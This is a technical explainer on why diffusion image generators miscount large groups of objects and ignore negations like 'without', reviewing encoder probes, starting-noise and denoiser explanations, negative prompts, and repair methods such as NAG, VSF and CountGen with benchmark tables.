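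A denoiser can also learn to respond strongly to small differences in its input, so two prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99 can in principle produce very different pictures. Only identical embeddings would make this impossible. But the denoiser will learn to amplify the difference only if doing so helps during training, and it helps little when captions rarely depend on the word "without".

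### Numbers and negation in newer encoders

Many generators now use T5 or a language model, neither of which learned its text vectors by matching captions to images. These encoders preserve number words reasonably well. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained probes to recover a number's value from a language model's vector for it. The same probes failed completely on random or shuffled vectors, so they were not just memorising a list.

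Yue and Vance found similar information in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A probe of its CLIP summary vector, trained on other number words, put small numbers in the right order 98% of the time and large ones 89%. T5 can also pass on small numbers by itself. When only T5 received "two" or "four", the larger number produced more objects in 85% of the pairs with different counts, the same as for CLIP. Large numbers also reach the denoiser, but in this generator they don't change the count in the right direction. The encoder therefore can't be the main reason the generator fails to draw twenty-five cups.

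Of the five generators in the study, the two that follow large numbers best, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein], both use language models as text encoders. This suggests that the encoder matters, but the generators also differ in size, training data and denoiser. SDXL, which uses only CLIP, follows large numbers somewhat better than two generators that use both CLIP and T5.

Much less is known about negation in these encoders. A search found no study that directly probed whether T5, or a language model used as a generator's encoder, represents which object a prompt excludes. Indirect evidence suggests that changing the type of encoder hasn't solved the problem. FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image use language models as encoders and still did badly on the negation benchmarks from Gautam and colleagues and Elfatairy and colleagues.

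A language model that can hold a conversation almost certainly represents the difference between "with a lamp" and "without a lamp" somewhere. If the vectors it passes on preserve that difference, these generators fit the third version of the claim, in which the denoiser doesn't use what it receives. But a generator may take its vectors from a layer where the difference is faint. In NegT2IBench's checks, vision-language models from the same Qwen family also gave inconsistent answers to negated questions.

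### Editing the vectors before drawing

Another approach changes the encoder's output and leaves the denoiser alone. *Negation without Confusion* argues that "bakery" is so closely tied to bread in the text vectors that "without bread" can't remove the bread. The same exclusion usually works for "room", which has no such tie.

Their method asks a language model for two sets of extra prompts. For "a shoe without laces", one set describes what to avoid, such as "a sneaker with clearly tied shoelaces", and the other describes what to draw, such as "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper". The method finds the main direction of each set and edits the original vector $x$:

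$$\hat{x}=(I-P_B)P_S\,x+P_S(I-P_B)\,x.$$

Here $P_S$ keeps only the part of a vector along the wanted direction, and $I-P_B$ removes the part along the unwanted one. Scores are averages over six negation words on TIFA, the test that asks a model questions about each picture:

| Generator | Text encoder | Original vectors | Edited vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.460 | 0.595 |
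| SDXL | CLIP | 0.476 | 0.518 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5 | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| FLUX.1 | T5 and CLIP | 0.661 | 0.842 |

The wording of the negation greatly affected the scores. On prompts with "without", the edit raised FLUX.1's score from 0.250 to 0.667. On prompts with "nobody", even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.950, perhaps because "nobody" doesn't name a separate object that the generator could draw by mistake. Participants in a 32-person study also preferred the edited images, both for following the prompt and for appearance.

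The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate comparison of the method's components, the full method scored 0.556 on FLUX.1, lower than the unedited generator in the main test. Results also depended on the extra prompts. When the instructions were carefully written and the best candidates were selected, the score was 0.650 with one language model and 0.711 with another. With noisy prompts chosen at random, the scores were 0.526 and 0.503.

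The edit is also closer to rewriting the prompt than to repairing the word "without". Each set contributes only one direction, so the formula turns the original vector into a mixture of those two directions and discards everything else. Much of the result therefore comes from a language model's positive descriptions of a shoe with no laces. These descriptions would help whether the encoder had lost the negation or the denoiser had ignored it.

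A competing method, NAG, changes the attention calculation inside the denoiser instead of editing the text vectors. It raised FLUX.1's score to 0.826, almost as high as the edit did, and the two methods got the same score on prompts with "without". Because changing the denoiser worked about as well as changing its input, the edit's success is not good evidence that the encoder caused the failure.

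## The explanation from the starting noise and the denoiser

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, words such as "twenty-five" reach the denoiser but don't change the count in the right direction, so part of the failure must arise after the encoder, while the image forms. The generator starts from random noise and sets most of the layout in its first few steps, and no part of a standard denoiser tracks the number of objects in the image.

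### Why the layout comes first

Only large shapes survive heavy noise. In flow matching, the array at noise level $t$ is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the picture and $\epsilon$ is the noise. Suppose one area of $x$ stands out from its surroundings by 1. At $t = 0.9$, it stands out by only 0.1, while the noise in each entry has a typical size of 0.9. A single entry therefore reveals almost nothing. Averaging over a block of 20 by 20 entries shrinks the noise twentyfold, to 0.045, and leaves the 0.1 intact. At this stage the denoiser can detect a broad shape but not a small one.

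Generation starts from random noise, which always has areas that happen to be slightly above or below average. The denoiser responds to these areas as it would to the faint remains of a real layout, even though the noise contains no picture. This is why objects tend to stay in the same places when the prompt changes but the seed does not.

*CountCluster* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) shows this with SDXL's attention maps for the prompt "A photo of four lemons". Early in denoising, the map for "lemons" already indicated roughly where the lemons would go. In one example, the map had too many bright regions, and the finished picture had too many lemons. In another, the regions ran together, and some of the lemons in the picture were merged.

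Yue and Vance measured when the number word has its effect. They replaced the number in a prompt with another for only five of the generator's 40 steps. For small numbers, the replacement moved the count towards the new number only when made in the earliest steps. SDXL and FLUX.2 [klein] behaved the same way.

### Why nothing keeps count

A denoiser updates every position in the picture at once, rather than drawing one cup at a time and keeping count. To draw exactly seven cups, it would have to work out the total from a half-formed picture, compare that with the prompt, and pass the result to every position.

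Attention can combine information from the whole picture, but it is poorly suited to counting. The attention weights add up to one, so the result is an average. If a position attends equally to the whole picture, and cups cover 30% of it, then cups supply 30% of the average. Five large cups and ten cups of half the area give the same result, so the average reflects the area the cups cover, not their number. A network could get around this by marking one spot in each cup and measuring the share of marked spots, but it would have to learn to do that.

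Training gives the denoiser little reason to learn to use the number in a caption, because a partly noisy picture often already shows where the objects are, and the number may then add little. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the number helps by adding noise to pictures of 1 to 50 rabbits and having FLUX.1-dev predict the noise with different numbers in the prompt. The number that gave the smallest error was taken as the model's answer. It was right 2.5% of the time, and 3.3% after extra training on counting, while guessing would be right 2% of the time. The search used few noise levels to limit computation, so some of the wrong answers may be due to measurement error.

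Other evidence suggests that the denoiser's internal signals do differ between right and wrong counts. Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CountSteer*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for one to four objects. They sorted 400 pictures by hand into equal groups with right and wrong counts, and recorded the query vectors in the cross-attention layers over the first ten steps. The two groups had visibly different distributions. They then added the difference between the group averages to the vectors during generation:

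$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $h$ is the current vector and $\alpha$ adjusts the strength at each step. Accuracy rose from 50% to 54%.

Boo and colleagues conclude that the model is implicitly aware of whether its count is correct, but the evidence can be explained without that. Query vectors come from the emerging picture, and a picture that will have five cats already differs from one that will have three. If most of the wrong pictures had too many objects, the difference between the averages may just point towards fewer objects. The improvement was also four pictures in a test of 100, which could easily be chance.

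### A theory of local drawing

The most precise account of how a denoiser can produce the wrong number of objects comes from a theory of why these models produce new images at all. A denoiser that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) argue in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that real denoisers avoid this because their design prevents a perfect fit. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same rule at every position and use only the area around that position.

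With those two restrictions, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula. At position $x$, it moves the noisy picture $z$ in the direction

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1-a^2}\sum_p w_p(x)\,\bigl(a\,p_0 - z(x)\bigr),\qquad w_p(x)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_{\Omega_x}-a\,p\|^2}{2(1-a^2)}\right).$$

The sum runs over every small patch $p$ in the training images. The middle pixel of the patch is $p_0$, $a$ is the factor by which the image's pixel values are scaled down at this noise level, and $z_{\Omega_x}$ is the part of the noisy image in a window around $x$. A patch gets a large weight if it resembles what is in the window. Nothing outside the window appears in the formula, so a distant object can't directly affect the result at $x$.

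Suppose the training set has two images, one all black and one all white, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels. The formula then produces a huge variety of black-and-white patterns. The only rule is that every pixel has the majority colour of its window. Each neighbourhood looks right, but the whole picture resembles neither training image.

Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula's pictures with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. On each of four sets of small images, the best-matching network's pictures were very close to the formula's, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96. The effective window began large and shrank to less than about five pixels in the late steps. By then, parts of a garment more than a few pixels apart developed separately, without any information about how many legs or sleeves were elsewhere. The formula and the trained networks both produced trousers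 with three legs and tops with three sleeves.

*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still describes generated images as mosaics of training patches, but this theory applies only partly to current generators. The theory doesn't include a text prompt, and attention in current generators lets distant positions exchange information. For a network with attention layers, the theory's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. Attention often seemed to turn the patchwork into a coherent object.

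Local drawing also explains counting failures better than negation failures. A denoiser that draws patches separately will miss a requirement like "seven cups", because the count depends on the whole picture. But a picture has no lamp as long as none of its parts contains one, so each patch could meet that requirement without information from the others, unless the lamp is large enough to span several patches. If "without a lamp" still produces a lamp, the denoiser's locality is probably not the cause.

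### More objects than the training pictures had

Working locally can even help a generator draw larger groups, if something else supplies the positions. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on computer-made scenes with one to three simple objects, then asked for more objects. The models received locations in one of several formats instead of number words. The table gives the highest count up to which each model succeeded at least sometimes.

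| Information about locations | Largest number of objects |
|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 3 |
| Grid marking one object at random | 2 |
| Grid marking one object at random, model forced to work locally | 9 |
| List of every object's coordinates, model forced to work locally | 9 |

All five models trained on scenes with the same range of objects. In the one that reached seven without help, each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby location marks. Bradley proves that this kind of dependence is equivalent to a scene that splits into independent parts:

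$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_k)=p(x_{\text{background}})\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j).$$

$M_j$ is the region that belongs to location $c_j$. For a model with this structure, a fourth object is just one more region to fill. Forcing the failing models to work locally made them succeed, which is good evidence that locality was the cause of success.

The word "seven" doesn't split up like this, because it doesn't refer to any one region of the picture. The denoiser first has to turn the word into seven locations, which Bradley's models never had to learn to do. Words that refer to places may not act locally either. For a prompt that lined up a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, removing a word from SDXL's input had nearly the same effect at different positions in the picture, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. Bradley describes this evidence as only suggestive.

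### Counts that cluster by starting noise

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a generator would learn to count from many accurate examples. They pasted line drawings of 250 kinds of animals, foods and other objects onto grey backgrounds, with each count from 1 to 50 equally common. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) and FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) on between 1,000 and 500,000 of these pictures. They then tested the models on rabbits, which weren't in the training pictures, and checked the results with an automatic counter that was right on 99.8% of a set of similar pictures.

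Exact accuracy stayed below 23% for every model and amount of data. Larger models did not consistently do better, and using more than 5,000 pictures brought no further gain. The captions were accurate, so wrong numbers in captions can't explain the low accuracy, and neither can a shortage of pictures with large groups.

To find out what determined the count, Zhao and colleagues combined each of 100 starting-noise arrays with 3,000 prompts in the version of FLUX.1-dev with 5,000 training pictures. The same noise tended to put objects in nearly the same places. When prompts requested 30 to 50 objects, many noise arrays also tended to produce a particular number of objects. One usually led to about 23 and another to about 40, and both did the same in a model with 100,000 training pictures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the noise largely determines the count and can override the prompt.

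They then wrote a layout into the noise. For a request of 20 rabbits, a program chose 20 boxes and scaled down the noise inside them, and the model trained and generated with noise of this kind. Exact accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%:

| Requested number | Exact, plain noise | Within two, plain noise | Exact, layout in the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 77.8% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 10–19 | 19.0% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
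| 20–29 | 3.0% | 46.0% | 96.2% |
| 30–50 | 3.8% | 21.4% | 75.0% |
| All | 20.0% | 51.2% | 85.3% |

The program did the counting here, so the last column shows only that the denoiser can fill the places it is given, even for numbers it almost never gets right from the prompt.

The third column is hard to reconcile with the claim that the noise fixes the count. If a noise array always gave the same number of objects, the result would be within two of the request for at most 5 of the 50 possible requests, or 10%. The model was within two 51.2% of the time, so the number in the prompt clearly had a large effect. The claim fits only for requests of 30 to 50, where a fixed number in the middle of the range would be within two of the request 24% of the time, slightly more often than the model was.

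Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the limitation is built into diffusion models, but their experiment cannot establish this. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original unchanged. Training lasted at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures, or 640,000 pictures in total, so it would have covered the largest dataset little more than once. Training from scratch is a stronger test, and the models trained that way in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* recovered their accuracy with 100,000 pictures, though these showed only one to ten spheres.

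The arrangement of objects in the training pictures also made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues filled a fixed 7-by-7 grid from the top left, so that each number of objects always filled the same cells, exact accuracy reached 41.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 52.7% for Large, compared with less than 19% for random arrangements. The models learned to connect a number with one layout much more easily than with the many layouts that share that number.

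Starting noise can't be the whole explanation, because token-by-token generators miscount too. On prompts from GeckoNum, GPT-4o drew the right number of objects every time when asked for one to three, but only 12.5% of the time when asked for ten. SimpleAR, a small token-by-token model, averaged 9.1% accuracy across requests for one to ten objects.

### The same-noise test

A generator that usually draws the wrong number may still be following the request roughly, or it may be ignoring it. Yue and Vance separate these cases by keeping the object and the starting noise the same and changing only the number in the prompt. If the number still has its proper effect, the larger request should usually produce more objects. Their measure, called order, is

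$$\text{order} = \Pr\left[\,n(c') > n(c)\ \middle|\ n(c')\neq n(c)\,\right],$$

where $c'$ is the larger of two requests, $c$ is the smaller one, and $n$ is the number of objects in the picture. Ties don't count. An order of 1 means that the larger request always wins, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

If two generators are each asked for 12, 16, 20 and 25 cups, the first might draw 9, 11, 11 and 14, and the second 14, 9, 12 and 10. Every count is wrong, so an exact-match test scores both at zero. The first has an order of 1, because the larger request produces more cups in five of the six pairs of requests and the sixth is a tie. The second has an order of 0.33, because the larger request produces more cups in only two of the six pairs.

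To judge what counts as a good score, Yue and Vance simulated a loose estimator. It multiplies the requested number by a random factor, typically up to about 1.35 or 1.57 in either direction, depending on how loose it is. Adding the mistakes that people make when they count crowded pictures gave the comparison in the last row:

| Generator | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Order, pairs that include 30 |
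|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Loose estimator | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | |

All five generators follow requests for small numbers of objects. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev stop doing so soon after ten, while FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image follow requests up to 25 about as well as the loose estimator. SDXL falls in between, and did better on objects that a detector could easily recognise. The results come from 16 kinds of object and one seed each, so small differences between generators mean little, but the best two did outperform the worst two when compared on the same objects.

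The loose estimator is exactly right on only 5% to 7% of requests for 12 to 30 objects. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which hardly follows such requests, is right on 4%. An exact-match test would need a very large number of pictures to tell the two apart, but the order measure does so easily. Giving partial credit for close counts doesn't solve this, because the imaginary generator that always draws sixteen objects has a lower average error than the loose estimator.

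FLUX.2 [klein] typically drew 20 objects when the prompt asked for 25, but only 9 when it asked for 30. FLUX.1-dev drew one or two when asked for 30. A generator that treated number words as points on a scale would not draw fewer objects when asked for more, even if it estimated badly.

### The layout stays but the count changes

If the starting noise fixed the count, changing the number in the prompt would not change the count. Yue and Vance tested this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 64 kinds of object. They measured how much of the layout stayed the same after each change by correlating tiny greyscale versions of the two pictures. They measured how much the count changed by the average change in $\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of objects. Going from 9 objects to about 16 is a change of 0.51.

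| Change | Layout kept, large numbers | Change in count, 2–8 | Change in count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| New seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photograph" instead of "photo" | | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| New fine noise, same coarse noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Changing the requested number affects the count far more than anything else does, and in the right direction, when the numbers are small, but when they are large it has about as much effect as changing the seed or writing "12" instead of "twelve". Across nine requests for between 12 and 30 objects, the larger request produced more objects in only half of the pairs whose counts differed.

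The last row of the table comes from an experiment that splits the noise by scale. A Fourier transform describes an array as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Yue and Vance kept the broad waves from one noise array and took the fine ones from another:

$$z_f = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[r\le f]\,F_1 + \mathbf{1}[r>f]\,F_2\bigr].$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are the transforms of the two arrays, $r$ is the number of waves that fit across the picture, and $f$ is the cut-off. With a cut-off of eight, this replaces 98% of the noise variance but keeps all structure broader than about an eighth of the picture.

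The new picture kept the layout as well as it did with a new number, but the count of a large crowd changed about two-thirds as much. When people counted a smaller set, the ratio was 0.69, with a wide margin of error (0.38 to 1.20). The average change was still two and a half times the difference between two human counts of the same picture.

Noise therefore doesn't simply fix the count. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the coarse noise determines where the main masses of the picture go, while the number of objects in a large group depends on finer details. A heap of coils can fill the same part of the picture whether it contains eight or twelve. Zhao and colleagues may have found a tighter link between noise and count because they trained their model on separate line drawings against plain grey, where each place in the layout holds exactly one object.

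For requests of 12 to 30 objects, the kind of object accounted for 66% of the variation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's counts, the starting noise for 8%, and the requested number for 0.2%. Part of the 66% may come from the detector, which misses some kinds of object altogether. Even so, the result suggests that the model has learned a usual group size for each kind of object, and that these defaults play a larger part in big groups than the errors alone would indicate.

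Lack of space doesn't explain the result. Adding "seen from far away" to the prompt roughly halved the area of each object, but the count still didn't follow the request. If objects merged at random, as in the collision model, that much extra room should have led to fewer mergers.

### A number word without a direction

A large number in the prompt affects Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's early steps. When Yue and Vance swapped "twelve" and "twenty-five" during the first five steps, 64% of the counts changed. Only 46% of those changes were towards the substituted number, and respelling the original number changed about as many counts.

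They tried several ways to give the word a direction. Amplifying the difference between the predictions for two large numbers didn't work. In another test, they added the difference between the denoiser's predictions for "four" and "two" to a request for twelve. The median number of objects fell from eight to four, though it should have risen if that difference meant "more". The generator seems to have learned "four" as a particular kind of picture, without a general idea of a larger number.

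Fine-tuning on 1,653 of the generator's own pictures, labelled with their counts, taught it to follow requests for up to about twelve objects. Beyond that, people who counted the objects found no clear advantage over a version trained on shuffled labels. That version typically drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25, so the generator can draw many objects. It also receives the requested number, but it doesn't reliably use that number to set how many objects it draws.

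### Showing the number instead of stating it

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced the right number of objects far more often when the number was also supplied as a picture. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the generator's own images, pasted the requested number of copies into a grid, and mixed the grid with noise at $t = 0.909$, so the picture contributed only about 9% of the array. The generator then ran its last 31 steps with the ordinary prompt. People found the right number in 59% of the resulting pictures, compared with 4% when the generator had only the prompt.

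Much of that success comes from copying. According to an automatic counter, a grid of plain ellipses in the object's average colour gave the right number 24% of the time, compared with 52% for the object itself. The ellipses better show the effect of layout alone. They still did far better than stating the number in words, in digits or as rows and columns, none of which gave the right number more than 7% of the time.

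When three generators received a grid with one number of objects and a prompt asking for another, they drew the prompt's number in at most 3.5% of pictures. They kept the grid's number in 50% to 64%, after an allowance for chance. The object named in the prompt had much more influence than the number. When the prompt asked for a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as the new object 75% of the time.

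This comparison put the number word at a slight disadvantage, because the grid entered near the end of the steps in which number words normally have their effect. Yue and Vance therefore started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at an earlier step, from a group of 16 to 20 objects, and asked for either 12 or 25. These large number words still barely changed the count.

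## Attempted repairs and what they show about the causes

Pasting in a grid corrects many counts without changing the encoder or the denoiser, so the generator can evidently draw the objects once their positions are chosen for it. Other repairs can also help test possible causes. If changing one part removes a failure, that part was probably involved, though a repair may also work by bypassing the fault.

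### Subtracting a lamp from a desk

With a negative prompt, the user types "a desk" in one field and "lamp" in another. The prediction for "lamp" then takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

$$e_{\text{guided}} = e_{\text{neg}} + w\,(e_{\text{pos}} - e_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $e_{\text{pos}}$ is the prediction for "a desk" and $e_{\text{neg}}$ is the prediction for "lamp". The table applies the formula to invented predictions at three positions, with $w = 4.5$. Suppose a higher value at the first position leads to a lamp, and a higher value at the second leads to a desk.

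| Position | Empty prompt | "A desk" | "Lamp" | Ordinary guidance | With the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a lamp might stand | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Desk top | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Bare wall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ordinary guidance makes a lamp more likely here. Desks often come with lamps, so "a desk" raises the first value slightly, and guidance amplifies that increase until it passes the value for "lamp". The negative prompt pushes the value far the other way, but it also weakens the desk. Pictures of lamps often include a desk, so the two predictions are close at the desk top, leaving the formula little difference to amplify.

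The theory behind this subtraction comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, who adapted it from earlier work on another kind of generative model. They combined concepts by multiplying probabilities for "and" and dividing them for "not":

$$p(x \mid \text{desk, not lamp}) \propto p(x)\,\frac{p(\text{desk}\mid x)}{p(\text{lamp}\mid x)}$$

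The term $p(\text{lamp}\mid x)$ measures how strongly the model associates picture $x$ with "lamp". A denoiser works with logarithms of probabilities, which turn the division into a subtraction. This gives $e_{\text{uncond}} + w(e_{\text{desk}} - e_{\text{lamp}})$, which differs from the usual negative-prompt formula only in starting from the empty prompt.

Dividing by $p(\text{lamp}\mid x)$ differs from applying a logical "not", which would multiply by $1 - p(\text{lamp}\mid x)$. Suppose the model assigns a lamp probability of 0.99 to a picture of a desk with a lamp, 0.01 to a desk by a window and 0.0001 to a desk in an empty grey room. Multiplying by the logical factor nearly eliminates the lamp picture and barely changes the other two. Division gives factors of about 1, 100 and 10,000. It reduces the lamp picture's likelihood relative to the window picture by the same amount, but also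 makes the grey room 100 times more likely relative to the window, although both pictures meet the request. A larger $w$ widens that gap. Division can also remove things that tend to appear with lamps, such as a warm glow.

Liu, Li and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they pointed out that the opposite of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise. They therefore always combine a negated concept with one the image should contain. The difficulty largely disappears in toy datasets with a fixed list of attributes. *CoInD* (2025), for example, tests requests such as a "4" that is neither green nor pink.

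A negative prompt also requires a user or a language model to first separate what the image should include from what it should exclude. The formula receives these as two texts, without the word "without". LMD uses a language model for this step, and Elfatairy and colleagues describe it as supplying the excluded object through the negative-prompt field.

### When the subtraction takes effect

The timing of the subtraction matters too. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and tracked the attention maps of single words. The map for "glasses" settled on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The predictions from the two prompts share only the half-formed picture, so the negative prompt's map can't settle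 on the glasses until a face has begun to appear. Over ten pairs of prompts with ten seeds each, the influence of excluded nouns peaked at around step 5.

Ban and colleagues think a negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling the part of the ordinary prediction that would draw it. In one successful case, the negative prompt's attention reached the location of a potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, it reached the right location only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete.

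Starting the subtraction earlier can add the object that the negative prompt is meant to remove. In one example, the generator drew glasses when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps, but drew none when there was no negative prompt. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. Against a plain background, subtracting an object's features leaves a pattern with the same outline as adding them would, and later steps can develop that pattern into the object. Ban and colleagues recommend applying the negative prompt in the middle of the process, which removes the object with less damage to the layout.

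The evidence comes from an old generator and partly from single examples. It still shows one way an excluded word can produce the object even if the encoder reads "without" correctly. The layout forms in the first few steps, when the subtraction is least reliable.

### Negative prompts in fast generators

Many newer generators need only one to eight steps, and the usual formula breaks down in them. After one large step, the predicted pictures for "a desk" and "lamp" may have little in common, so the difference between them no longer isolates the lamp. The method called NAG, from Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, moves the subtraction into the attention layers:

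$$\tilde{Z} = Z^{+} + \phi\,(Z^{+} - Z^{-})$$

$Z^{+}$ and $Z^{-}$ are the attention outputs for the wanted and unwanted prompts, and $\phi$ sets the strength. NAG then limits the size of $\tilde{Z}$ and blends it with $Z^{+}$, which keeps the values close to those the network normally handles. In the main test, NAG raised CLIP scores from about 31 by 0.4 to 0.7 points on all seven generators. But the negative prompt in that test was always "Low resolution, blurry", so the scores don't measure how well NAG leaves out objects.

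Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, did test exclusions. Attention weights can't be negative, so their method changes the sign of the values instead:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(K^{+}\oplus K^{-})^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)(V^{+}\oplus -\alpha V^{-})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the wanted and unwanted prompts into one list, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction is strongest where the unwanted object is forming. For example, positions where a lamp is forming match the key for "lamp" and receive that word's value with a minus sign, while positions on a bare wall barely match the key and change little.

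Guo and Du's test, NegGenBench, has 200 pairs of prompts that exclude something essential, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model answered one question about the main object and another about the excluded part, and also rated image quality. Guo and Du warn that the model scores generously, and that a quality score below 0.90 usually means visible damage.

| Method | Main object present | Excluded part absent | Quality |
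|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 99.0% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 100.0% | 30.0% | 0.956 |
| NAG | 99.3% | 22.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for exclusion | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.901 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 98.0% | 42.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, tuned for exclusion | 87.0% | 54.5% | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 70.5% | 0.954 |
| Nano Banana | 98.5% | 49.8% | 0.980 |

VSF's lead was larger when people labelled the pictures, at 55% against 25% for the tuned version of NAG, but the labels covered only ten selected prompts with two seeds each. Pushing away from a concept can also remove things that should stay in the picture. The stronger setting of VSF removed more of the excluded parts, but it also lost the main object in 13% of pictures.

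These results suggest that the word "without" doesn't explain the whole problem. A negative prompt removes that word, yet the ordinary method still left the excluded part in 70% of pictures. Asking for the whole object probably brings the part back, since nearly every picture of a bicycle has wheels. This is good evidence that learned defaults contribute to failures on prompts of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for prompts such as a desk without a lamp, because a lamp is less closely tied to a desk than wheels are to a bicycle.

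The wording still matters somewhat. Qwen-Image left out the excluded part in 19.0% of pictures when the part was listed in the negative prompt, and in 10.0% when the main prompt contained the negation. GPT-4o did far better than any open system, which is consistent with the lead Gautam and colleagues found for its successor, GPT-Image-1.5.

### Rewriting the prompt and planning the layout

A language model can also remove a negation from a prompt by describing what should appear instead. This probably accounts for much of DALL·E 3's improvement on "something that is not a potato" when GPT-4 rewrote the prompt. This repair works whether the encoder misrepresents "not" or the denoiser fails to use it, so its success doesn't show which problem causes the failure.

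Rewriting the prompt helps less with counting. In *Make It Count*, Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024) replaced "three cats" with "a cat and a cat and a cat", which removes the number word, and SDXL became less accurate. They also tested several ways of planning a layout, including their own method, CountGen. The table gives the share of pictures in which people counted the right number of objects, for requests of two to ten objects in two sets of prompts.

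| Method | CoCoCount | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 26% | 29% |
| SDXL, object repeated in the prompt | 18% | 14% |
| Layout from GPT-3.5 | 26% | 15% |
| Random layout with Bounded Attention | 30% | 35% |
| DALL·E 3 | 38% | 36% |
| CountGen | 54% | 48% |

The GPT-3.5 result understates how well the approach can work. The language model writes coordinates for one box per object, but the software often failed to read its answers. The system produced images for only 134 of the 200 CoCoCount prompts and 89 of the 218 others, and the failures were counted as wrong. Among prompts that did produce an image, accuracy was about 39% and 37%, respectively. The system also uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator than SDXL.

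CountGen starts from the layout that SDXL was going to draw anyway. It has four steps:

1. SDXL runs to the halfway point. Cross-attention maps show which parts of the picture belong to the requested object.
2. One self-attention layer has different features for each copy of the object. The program groups positions with similar features and counts the groups.
3. If there are too many groups, the program deletes the smallest. If there are too few, a small network called ReLayout adds one at a time, in a place that suits the others. A row of five kittens on a branch gains a sixth in the same row.
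4. SDXL starts again, with a penalty that pushes the object into the planned regions. A mask stops background positions from reading object positions, which prevents extra copies.

To train ReLayout, Binyamin and colleagues made about 10,000 pairs of SDXL pictures with the same seed and prompts that differed by one object. They kept only pairs in which the number of objects pictured also differed by one.

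CountGen beat every other method on requests for more than three objects, while DALL·E 3 was slightly ahead on two and three. CountGen was not designed for large groups, and its lead over SDXL on NumBench's partial-credit scale shrinks from 0.14 for 1–25 objects to 0.05 for 76–100. It takes about 36 seconds per picture, compared with 8 for SDXL, and sometimes produces plainer backgrounds.

The second step is the most informative about the cause. Halfway through generation, SDXL's internal features distinguish one kitten from another well enough for an outside program to count them, but SDXL itself has no step that counts them and compares the total with the prompt. This information may also come too late. Some copies still had similar features before the halfway point, and Yue and Vance found that words for small numbers have their effect in the earliest steps of generation.

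The placement of the boxes matters as well as their number. Placing them at random barely improved on SDXL, while the same drawing method reached more than 40% accuracy on CoCoCount with CountGen's layouts. A layout is probably easier for the model to fill when it is close to the one the starting noise would have produced. Even so, CountGen got nearly half its pictures wrong, partly because SDXL sometimes drew several objects in a region meant for one. Writing the layout into the noise worked better, but on much simpler pictures.

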